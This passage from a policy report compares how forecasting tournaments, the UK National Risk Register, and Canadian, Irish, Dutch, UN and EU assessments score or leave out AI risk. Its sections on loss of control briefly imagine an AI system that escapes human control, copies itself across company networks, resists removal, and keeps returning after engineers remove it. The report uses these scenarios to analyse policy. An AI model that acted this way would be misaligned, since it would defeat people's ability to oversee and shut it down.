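The institute surveyed members of the public alongside the tournament. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A percentage scale draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99, an effect known as anchoring. This probably explains why the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 was 1%, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure.

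Some readers of the study asked whether the experts' 3% for AI might also be an artefact of the scale. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee cited no test of it on either group. The scale changed the public's estimates a millionfold, so even a much weaker effect could change an expert's estimate tenfold. The order of the dangers would stay the same if the scale affected every estimate in the same proportion, but nobody has shown that it does.

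### No feedback on rare events

Forecasters cannot learn from wrong predictions about extinction as they do on other subjects. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, three researchers behind the tournament, raised this problem before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), they wrote that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

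The substitute was reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. There is some evidence that people who score well on this measure also forecast well over short periods.

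But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another's answers, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which would fall in the lowest likelihood band of the British register, and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have assigned 99.99% to the outcome and the experts 99.65%. These probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.003, so the result would give almost no reason to trust one group more than the other. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which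 superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 9%. That question is a much sharper test, but it tests their views of AI progress rather than of its dangers.

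## The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

British officials score dozens of dangers for likelihood and impact, including some that have never happened, but AI is not on the grid they publish in the National Risk Register. They class it as a chronic risk and describe it in a separate document without numerical scores. This separation dates from a review after the Covid-19 pandemic, when critics complained that the assessment method neglected slow and unlikely dangers.

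### How a danger gets its scores

The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which government departments and local emergency planners use. Early public editions contained much less. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first to share the classified assessment's structure and method, though officials still withhold some material for security or commercial reasons. It had 89 risks, compared with 38 in the 2020 edition, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks.

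Officials score a risk only if it meets a threshold. In an earlier round of the classified assessment, an event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to instructions in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence. For an attack, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability and that the country was vulnerable. A risk that scored zero on several kinds of impact was unlikely to qualify.

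A department or other public body owns each risk and has to assess it. The owner works out a reasonable worst-case scenario with experts, then estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In the 2026 edition's pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Panels from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the owner's evidence and look for inconsistent scores. Some panels cover one type of danger, such as cyber attacks, while others check one type of harm, such as damage to the environment, across many risks.

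Officials use the same five-point scales for everything, over two years for malicious risks and five for all others:

| Score | Likelihood within the time horizon | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
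| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at 25% because every risk in the register is fairly improbable. British intelligence analysts use a scale that classes a 25% to 35% chance as "unlikely".

The seven dimensions of impact also include public behaviour (such as outrage), security and international relations. Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5. A danger that kills few people can therefore reach the top band by cutting off power or water. Owners also rate their confidence in each score, and lines around the plotted point show the uncertainty.

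Officials normally score risks despite uncertainty, and these scores can change a great deal. "Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" had an impact score of 1 in 2023 and 2025. In the 2026 edition it scores 5, in the same cell of the risk matrix as pandemics. The UK Government said further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. This was a large correction for a hazard that engineers understand well, because each step on the scale represents roughly five times as many deaths and ten times the cost.

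### What the critics said after Covid-19

Covid-19 exposed a different weakness in the register, which had underestimated how many people an emerging disease could kill. In the 2017 edition, the government gave pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. It expected 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from influenza but at most 100 from an emerging disease, a category that included new coronaviruses. In a January 2023 debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a House of Lords inquiry into the system, contrasted that figure with the 211,000 deaths that followed (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The head of the government's emergency planning unit had told his committee that other countries regarded the British assessment as a gold standard.

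Officials' main mistake was choosing a scenario in which the disease infected only several thousand people, since they had rated an outbreak as quite probable. A scored AI entry would have the same problem, because its score would depend on which of many possible scenarios its owner picked.

The House of Lords committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), drew on 85 witnesses and a restricted version of the classified assessment. The committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. It concluded that the assessment process failed to account for chronic risks and for risks that trigger one another, and that it was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. The committee also thought that plotting likelihood against impact could mislead ministers about priorities and give them false confidence. It wanted a more dynamic assessment, directly linked to preparation, and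 much less secrecy.

*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, supported the criticism that the assessment neglected risks that emerge slowly or are unlikely to occur within two years. It also pointed out that the government's first National AI Strategy, published in 2021, had promised to take seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose goals do not match people's. The government had therefore acknowledged this danger, but its main risk assessment was badly designed to record it. The submission was not wholly independent of the Lords committee's criticism, because Lord Rees, a co-founder of the centre, sat on the committee.

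A two-year horizon illustrates the bias the committee described. Suppose a danger has no chance of striking in the next three years and a 20% chance in the seven years after that. It would score in the lowest band, or more likely not appear at all, until the fourth year was less than two years away. By then it might be too late to train specialists or pass laws.

### What changed, and what happened to chronic risks

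The government reviewed the classified assessment over the next two years, drawing on the Lords inquiry and criticism from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It described this as the most substantial review since the assessment began. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who answered the January 2023 debate, called the committee's work "of the highest quality", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

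Officials extended the horizon for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario, and added a measure of the government's ability to keep delivering services. By 2025 they had also begun to reassess each risk whenever the evidence changed, rather than all risks in one large round, much as the Lords had asked.

The 2020 register included several chronic risks, among them serious and organised crime. The 2023 edition kept only acute risks. The government said this would make the register more useful to emergency planners, and promised a separate process for chronic risks. The change addressed the complaint that a matrix is poorly suited to slow-moving dangers. But the committee had complained that the main assessment neglected chronic risks, and for two years the change left the public with even less information about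 them.

The longer, five-year horizon captures only a little more of the risk from AI, because the Forum's respondents and the tournament's forecasters expected most of the danger to fall over much longer periods. Officials also still assess malicious uses of AI over only two years.

### AI in the register, 2023 to 2026

It is not entirely clear whether AI appeared in the register before 2023. The 2023 edition introduces its boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime, and AI as examples of chronic risks "previously found" in the register. The crime box cites an entry in the 2020 edition, but the AI box does not. The same chapter also describes AI as "another risk being examined by the government", which suggests that it was new.

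| Publication | Number of risks | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| *National Risk Register*, August 2023 | 89 acute risks | A box among the examples of chronic risks |
| *National Risk Register*, 2025 | 89 acute risks | A title in a list of chronic risks |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis*, July 2025 | 26 chronic risks | An entry of four pages, without scores |
| *National Risk Register*, July 2026 | 95 acute risks | A chronic risk that owners of acute risks must consider |

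The 2023 box on AI covers opportunities as much as dangers. It mentions the global AI safety summit that Britain was about to host and a planned "central risk function" to identify and monitor AI risks. The examples of harm in the main text are more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. In the same passage, officials wrote that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", so they recognised from the start that it could cause emergencies as well as gradual harm, but they classified it only as a chronic risk.

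The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) repeats that passage almost word for word. It replaces the four boxes with the titles of the chronic risks officials had identified, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". The assessments behind the titles remained classified.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published those assessments in July 2025. The document groups its 26 risks into seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity, and the economy. One risk, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because officials are still reviewing it. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science chose the risks after consulting departments and outside experts. They gathered evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which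 other risks it could affect.

The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials describe a wide range of harm:

- biased decisions that hurt vulnerable groups
- training data that attackers have corrupted
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- disinformation, fraud and images of child sexual abuse
- cyber attacks by people who previously lacked the skill
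- job losses, which could also shrink the tax base
- greater global inequality and energy use

Officials are unsure how many jobs AI will displace over the longer term and whether an arms race will prevent countries from agreeing on how to manage its misuse. They list some existing measures, including the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Nearly all of the entry is about misuse, bias and disruption to work. It does not mention that people might lose control of AI systems. The closest it comes is a warning in its definition that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

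Officials did not give the entry a score, likelihood or rank among the 26, so readers cannot tell how serious they consider AI relative to the other risks. Their reason was that scoring by probability works less well for chronic risks. This is convincing for a gradual loss of jobs, which involves no single event whose likelihood anyone could estimate, but less convincing for some other items in the entry. The accompanying map links AI to seven other risks, and two of them, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, are acute risks with their own scores.

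Officials suggest that an organisation use the document by picking several chronic risks, imagining how they might combine, and following the consequences up to 20 years ahead. In their example, which involves AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common and firms cannot hire enough people to defend themselves. This kind of exercise can reveal weaknesses in a company's plans without any estimate of probability, but it cannot determine how much a minister should spend on AI risks instead of flood defences.

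The entry is also likely to become outdated quickly. Its examples of what AI can do include passing exams and making images from written prompts. The government has promised only that a new analysis will come before the end of the current Parliament.

### The 2026 edition

The government published the current register on 14 July 2026. It added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, on which Britain now relies less. The additions include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and interference in the democratic process. Another is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024.

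The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links the new cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Darren Jones, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention. AI did not become one of the seven, however, and the government's guide to the new edition again lists it with climate change and antimicrobial resistance as an example of a chronic risk.

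At every update, owners of acute risks still have to provide evidence of how AI affects those risks. If AI makes a serious cyber attack more likely, the score for that risk should rise.

This effect is hard to see on the public grid. The point for cyber attacks on infrastructure was in the same cell in 2023, 2025 and 2026, with a moderate impact and a likelihood between 5% and 25%. AI may have made little difference to the most serious attacks, but the method could also hide a large difference. The likelihood could rise from 6% to 24% without changing the score, and the point is an average of several scenarios.

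### Where the loss of control belongs

The same arrangement works well for climate change, because the register scores the heatwaves, droughts, storms and floods that cause much of its sudden harm in Britain. The register also covers much of the harm from AI misuse, under cyber attacks, biological attacks or, since 2026, interference in democracy.

If an AI system escaped human control, copied itself across company networks and resisted removal, it would not fit the usual idea of a cyber attack, because no hostile state or criminal need have launched it. "Digital resilience failure" might cover some of the consequences, but officials modelled that risk on an outage, and a faulty update does not react to engineers' repairs as such an AI system would.

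In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied on 25 February, did not say yes or no. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the government keeps all the risks under review so that the scenarios remain the best ones for emergency planning, and that AI was already a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. The next edition of the national register, in July, did not add AI as a risk.

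The department's register probably grew out of the central risk function that the government promised in 2023. Jarvis's answer shows that the register exists, how broad it is, and that officials have written at least some scenarios for a loss of control. Jarvis gave no likelihoods, impact scores or time horizons, and did not say whether the department uses the same five-point scales. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a loss of control with a pandemic or a power cut, and hospitals and electricity companies cannot plan for scenarios they have not seen.

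Other ministers' answers add little. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd answered a question about whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security. She said that experts disagreed about such systems but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the department, said that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including very rapid progress with transformative effects on society, according to the same source.

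### The case for a scored entry

In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience objected that the register did not list AI among its acute risks, even though the government admitted that AI could be one. The centre gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of sudden harm that AI could make worse. It also asked the government to name the department responsible for each risk and each measure against it, and to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years.

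The government's position has some merit because planners prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs generators in a blackout whether a storm, a hacker or an AI system cut the power. An entry for AI could also lead to false precision, which the Lords committee criticised in the existing scores.

The lack of a precedent does not explain the omission. In the 2026 edition, officials put the likelihood of "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" between 1% and 5% and its impact at 4. No such miscalculation has ever led to a nuclear strike, so they must have relied on judgement to reach those figures, as they would for AI.

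Low probability does not obviously rule out inclusion either. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, or roughly 1 in 80,000 a year over about eight years. That is just above the old threshold of 1 in 100,000. The AI experts' estimate of 0.35% is about 1 in 2,300 a year. Both estimates are unreliable, and the threshold comes from an earlier version of the method.

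Such an entry would not stand out on the grid. With an impact score of 5 and a likelihood in one of the two lowest bands, it would sit close to a civil nuclear accident and be rated much less likely than a pandemic. The score would probably disappoint campaigners who hope it would show how grave the danger is, because an accident that killed 1,100 people in Britain would get the same impact score.

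The practical gains would come from the rest of the entry. Somebody would have to write a scenario that people outside government could read and criticise, panels would have to test it, and the published text would list what the country needs to respond. The risk's owner might do better with a modest scenario than with a global catastrophe. For example, if an AI agent disabled payments or hospital records for two weeks and kept returning after engineers removed it, planners could ask who has the authority to shut down a data centre and how long that would take.

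CLTR also proposed scoring the country's vulnerability to each risk alongside its likelihood. Officials would record which safeguards exist, how well they work, and how quickly a danger could develop. This would suit AI because people whose estimates of the chance of a loss of control differ a hundredfold could still agree on whether Britain has a tested plan for one. The government already considers vulnerability when it estimates the likelihood of an attack, so the proposal would extend this practice to other risks.

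*Are we ready?* (2026), published by a new House of Lords committee in November, concluded that most plans still deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or set off one another. It quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI was "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The remark supports the government's treatment of AI as a driver of other dangers. The report also repeats a complaint from 2021 that a grid plotting each risk as a separate point cannot show one cause raising several risks at once.

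## Risk assessments by other governments, the European Union and the United Nations

Other governments have also found it hard to compare AI with risks such as floods and pandemics, and have treated it in four different ways. Two public bodies have used surveys to score it. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, asked about 35 possible upheavals, and the United Nations asked about 28 global risks. Both scores are based on respondents' opinions, not on worst-case scenarios like those British officials write.

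The Irish government lists AI as a strategic risk but does not score it. A Dutch national security analysis treats AI as a driver that strengthens existing threats to the country. Civil protection risk registers, such as those of Switzerland and Norway, have left AI out.

| Assessment | Treatment of AI | Time horizon and result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 | Scored in a survey | Respondents chose from 1 to 10 or more years; 6th of 35 for likelihood and impact combined |
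| United Nations, survey of 2024 | Scored in a survey, together with other frontier technologies | Until 2050; 17th of 28 for importance |
| Ireland, 2024 | Strategic risk | No score |
| Netherlands, December 2024 | Driver of other risks | No score |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Absent | None |
| Norway, 2019 | Absent | None |
| United Nations list of hazards, 2020 | Absent | None |

### Ireland and the Netherlands

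Ireland has two documents called "National Risk Assessment". The office of the Taoiseach (prime minister) has published an overview of strategic risks almost every year since 2014, while the Department of Defence carries out its own assessment every three years, according to the OECD's *Country case study Ireland*.

The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists 24 risks in five groups. "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" is listed first in the technological group, followed by energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The assessment also includes housing, migration and the future direction of the European Union, so a risk did not have to resemble an emergency to be included.

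The 2023 edition of Ireland's National Risk Assessment listed 25 risks. The government held a public consultation on a draft list from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to February 2023. It warned that people might use AI to spread conspiracies, and that AI could reshape jobs and create political instability, according to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023). The risks were not scored, so readers cannot tell whether the government considers AI a bigger problem than, for example, the housing shortage.

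The Netherlands has a longer tradition of formally scoring risks. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of national security analysts, described a few threats a year as scenarios until 2014 and published a broader security profile in 2016. Its current government-wide risk analysis, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*, dates from 2022 and informs the national security strategy, crisis management and estimates of the country's resilience.

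*Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), a Dutch study published in December 2024, examines AI's effects on each of the country's security interests in turn. It covers AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models under territorial security, and dependence on large technology companies and on the foreign countries that supply AI under economic security. The British analysis hardly covers these dependencies. A country can depend on a foreign supplier for years without any visible harm, so a register of emergencies would probably not include it.

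The Dutch approach shows where AI could do damage, but it does not let ministers compare that risk with the risk of a flood. The scored risk analysis is also getting old. It predates ChatGPT, but the Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* confirms that it remains the basis for the whole government. The *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* updates the analysis theme by theme and adds a section on organised crime, which was not a theme in the original. Analysts could add one on AI in the same way, without waiting for a new edition of the full analysis.

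### Canada's survey of 35 disruptions

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), by the foresight centre Policy Horizons Canada, lists 35 disruptions, meaning events or circumstances that could change how Canadians live and work. The centre identified them through a literature review, expert interviews, conversations with policymakers and workshops with foresight specialists. The list includes "Civil war erupts in the United States" and "Homemade bioweapons go viral", but also some disruptions that are not obviously bad, such as "The North experiences an economic boom". Policy Horizons stresses that the disruptions are plausible and that the document is not a forecast.

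Policy Horizons defines its AI entry, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", much more mildly than the title suggests: AI develops quickly and people use it everywhere, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where and how others are using it. The entry also lists possible consequences, though not a system that resists human control: developers who cut corners under competitive pressure, breaches of privacy and copyright, biased decisions, a flood of undetectable AI-made content, attacks on weak points in infrastructure, and heavy use of energy and water.

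About 500 people from inside and outside the federal government, including foresight experts, answered the survey. They rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and said when it could occur, on a scale from one year to ten or more. Policy Horizons averaged the answers and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined, but did not explain how it combined them.

| Combined rank | Disruption | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact | Could occur in |
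|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 7 years |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 7 | 5 | 6 years |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | Outside top 10 | 5 years |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Outside top 10 | 6 years |
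| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | Outside top 10 | 10 | 8 years |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 6 | Outside top 10 | 5 years |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | Outside top 10 | 3 | 6 years |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | Outside top 10 | 9 | 6 years |

AI ranked sixth overall, despite being tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact, because it scored fairly well on both measures. Most of the other leading risks scored much better on one than the other. Respondents put a world war first for impact but thought it too unlikely to reach the combined top ten. They put "People cannot afford to live on their own" third for likelihood, but its lower impact score kept it off the combined list. AI must have had a higher impact score than downward social mobility, which ranked above it for likelihood but eighth overall.

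The Canadian result is nearly the reverse of the forecasting tournament's, where participants thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely but potentially worse than anything else on the list. Most of the difference comes from how the risks were defined. Canadian respondents were judging a confusing and badly governed spread of AI, which is quite likely and falls well short of a catastrophe.

Policy Horizons points out that, on average, respondents expected none of the disruptions within two years or after ten, but an average on a scale that stops at "10+" will almost never reach either end. Someone who thought AI would outpace society in 2050 could only choose "10+", which pulls the average towards the present. Someone who thought it had already happened had to choose at least one year. The likelihood question also set no deadline, so a respondent who thought a disruption unlikely by 2030 but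 likely by 2045 had to decide which view to report.

The definition of the top-ranked disruption, in which people can no longer tell true from false, also includes AI-made content. Like the World Economic Forum's respondents, the Canadians ranked a specific effect of AI above AI in general and expected it sooner.

Respondents then imagined that one of seven disruptions selected by Policy Horizons had happened, and picked two others that would become more likely. AI was one of six closely connected disruptions in the top ten, along with cyberattacks, the loss of shared truth, the breakdown of democracy, overwhelmed emergency services and rule by billionaires. Policy Horizons concludes that these links make each of the six even more probable, and warns of a "perfect storm". This conclusion is stronger than the answers support, because Policy Horizons itself concedes that the links do not imply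 cause and effect. Respondents may well also have considered the links when they first rated likelihood, in which case raising the ratings because of them would count them twice.

Policy Horizons also identified eight "underanticipated" disruptions that it thought respondents had underestimated, including a world war and the failure of antibiotics. It reasoned that people may call a severe event improbable because they find it hard to imagine. AI, as described in the survey, did not need this correction. An actual loss of control over AI might have needed it, but the survey did not include one. Policy Horizons Canada's next work on the subject, *Foresight on AI* (2025), offers ten insights and invites readers to question their assumptions, but does not compare AI with other dangers.

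### The United Nations' first Global Risk Report

In 2021, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a regular report on global risks. According to the questionnaire (United Nations, 2024), the UN worked on the report with an institute for the public understanding of risk at the National University of Singapore and planned to launch it before a summit in September 2024. The report did not appear until July 2025, according to the IEF's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025), so its questionnaire answers were more than a year old by then.

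The United Nations (2024) compiled its list of risks more carefully than most assessments do. Staff and partners collected over 100 risks from more than 40 risk reports. The Pardee Center at the University of Denver defined each one, reviewed the research on it, and estimated its likelihood by 2050 and its possible impact. More than 20 specialists nominated from across the UN system reviewed the shortened list, and senior UN committees endorsed the final 28. However, the published ranking uses only survey respondents' ratings, not the Pardee Center's estimates.

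The survey ran online from February to May 2024. The UN kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses. It excluded 144 from people who had not consented, 511 with too few answers, six duplicates from member states and 14 it could not classify. Risk experts and academics made up 39% of the final sample and civil society organisations 35%. Only 10% came from business, compared with 38% in the Forum's latest survey. Official representatives of 83 member states also took part.

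About 46% of the UN's respondents lived in Europe or Northern America and 20% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 6% of the Forum's respondents in sub-Saharan Africa. The UN sample is therefore less dominated by companies and rich countries than the Forum's, but it is still not representative of the world, with only 27 respondents from Oceania.

#### Importance

Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the impact would be if it did. Unlike the Forum since 2022, the UN asked about likelihood and severity separately, and it then combined the ratings into one figure for "importance". The UN does not give the formula, but the figures run from 23.4 to 37.2, which two seven-point ratings can produce only if they are multiplied. The highest possible figure would be 49.

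"Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" ranked 17th with a score of 31.0, which corresponds to a rating of about 5.6 on both scales. Climate change inaction ranked first.

| Risk | Rank for importance | Importance | Preparedness, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Mis- and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
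| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 |

Only 1.9 points separate the 12th risk from the 21st in this ranking, so a slightly different group of respondents could easily have put AI at 13th or 20th instead of 17th. The UN had already removed every risk that seemed improbable or minor, so AI's place does not mean that respondents thought it harmless.

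The definition covers intended and unintended harm from progress in AI "and related technological capabilities", and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Misinformation and inequality are also separate risks on the same list, ranked third and fifth. Like the Forum's entries, this one groups AI with other technologies and is ranked against some of the harms it includes.

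When the UN asked when each risk would do significant harm to a substantial part of humanity, 42% of respondents chose the next one to seven years for AI, the highest share for any risk in that period. Respondents could pick only one period, and more than 70% thought that misinformation, inequality and geopolitical tensions were already doing such harm, which limited the share those risks could get for later periods. The result is compatible with AI's low two-year rank in the Forum's survey a few months earlier, because most of the seven-year window lies beyond two years.

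AI ranked among the top ten risks only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia (90 respondents) and in Northern Africa and Western Asia (71 respondents). It did not make the top ten in Europe and Northern America, which supplied nearly half of all respondents.

#### Preparedness

The UN survey is the only one considered here that asked how ready the world is for these risks. Each respondent rated five risks, chosen at random from the 28, on how well multilateral institutions could spot them in advance, make them less likely and limit the damage, again from 1 to 7. The UN averaged the three ratings. With 1,111 respondents, at most about 200 people rated AI.

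AI scored 4.2 for spotting the risk, 4.0 for reducing it and 4.1 for limiting the damage. Its shortfall was mainly in spotting the risk, where the average risk scored 4.7 and climate change 5.5. Institutions have panels of scientists and decades of measurements to warn them about the climate, but nothing as established for AI. AI's average of 4.1 made it the eighth worst-prepared of the 28 risks, and outer space events came last.

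The UN then charted the risks by importance and preparedness and prioritized 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", which are important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. AI is one of them, although it ranked 17th for importance. It is in a technological group with cybersecurity breakdown and the concentration of power in technology companies.

How AI got on the list is less clear than the chart suggests. The spread of terrorist and criminal groups had the same importance score as the concentration of technological power, 30.8, and institutions were less prepared for it (3.9 against 4.1), but it is not on the list. Large-scale pollution is on the list, even though its preparedness score of 4.6 is well above the average of 4.3. Some judgement about which risks belong together must have shaped the selection, so AI's place on the list is weaker evidence than its scores.

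The UN also wrote four scenarios of the world up to 2050, each built around one vulnerability. For the technological group it chose a worldwide cybersecurity failure. AI appears in the scenarios mostly as a tool. In the bleakest one, countries that can combine satellite data with AI protect their own people from environmental disasters and gain power over those that cannot.

### The second edition, September 2026

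The UN published the second edition of its risk assessment on 15 September 2026. It covered the same 28 risks as the first and surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries. The UN reported that concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, had risen sharply since 2024. Respondents still rated climate change inaction the most important risk, while biorisks and new pandemics fell the most in importance.

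allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of an article by the UN's news service, reports that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America, which had the most respondents two years earlier. Worry about AI and the power of technology companies also grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where AI was already in the top ten.

War climbed 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to strike, and 36% of them now expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) lists the other risks that rose sharply as a financial crisis, a collapse of supply chains and a cybersecurity breakdown. AI is not among them, perhaps because so many people had already expected it to strike soon.

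Respondents again thought institutions were least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua reports that AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, compared with 21st in the first edition, a rank worked out from the published scores. The three-place fall may mean little, because AI, geoengineering and the concentration of technological power all scored 4.1 in 2024 and any small change would reorder them.

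Like the Forum's ranking, this one partly reflects the news. Pandemics fell in the ranking as Covid-19 receded, war rose as wars dominated the news, and some of the rise in concern about AI probably also reflects news coverage. The UN presents the report as a snapshot of perceptions and warns that environmental risks that fell in the ranking have become less visible, not less dangerous.

### The European Union and the UN list of hazards

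The European Union does not yet have a common risk register. Since 2013, EU civil protection law has required member states to send the European Commission summaries of their national risk assessments, which the Commission has used to compile overviews. These overviews are organised around disasters such as floods, wildfires, epidemics and industrial accidents, together with terrorism and cyber threats, and none has had a separate chapter on AI. In March 2025 the Commission promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats across all sectors by the end of 2026.

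In October 2023 the European Commission named AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as four technologies whose risks member states should jointly assess. It was concerned with economic security, especially the leakage of European technology to rivals. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets rules accordingly, so a hiring tool can rank above a spam filter. Neither exercise compares AI with hazards such as pandemics.

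The UN's office for disaster risk reduction uses a different list from the Global Risk Report. In 2020, it and the International Science Council published a review of 302 hazards, from tsunamis and locusts to malware and data breaches, to give national registers a common vocabulary. The list did not include AI, although the UN's official definition of a hazard would have allowed it. That definition covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or social and economic disruption.

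### Why civil protection registers leave AI out

The 2020 reviewers wanted hazards that could affect a community, that people could act against before and after the event, and that could be measured in space and time. A flood easily meets all three criteria. The harms that most people associate with AI, such as biased decisions or the slow loss of office jobs, fail the last one because nobody can map their boundaries or say what day they began.

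Whether a national risk assessment lists AI also depends partly on which part of government writes it. Civil protection agencies run rescue services, stockpiles and warning systems, and they write scenarios for events that these resources can deal with. Switzerland's 2020 analysis covered 44 hazards, including power shortages, earthquakes and cyber attacks, and Norway's 2019 crisis scenarios were similar. In most countries, other ministries are responsible for AI. In Ireland, for example, the prime minister's office produces the document that lists AI, and the department in charge of emergency planning produces a different one.

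An agency also cannot say much about a technology that changes within months if it revises its scenarios every three years or more and needs experts to agree on each number. The Norwegian and Swiss editions both came out before ChatGPT was released.

As in Britain, these reasons justify leaving out AI's gradual effects better than they justify leaving out its sudden failures. Malware also has no fixed location and spreads across borders in hours, yet the UN's list includes it and the Swiss analysis includes cyber attacks. A runaway AI agent would be just as measurable. Agencies accepted cyber attacks as a hazard after they had incidents to study, and they may not accept AI until they have AI incidents to study.

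## The United States government's assessment of global catastrophic risks

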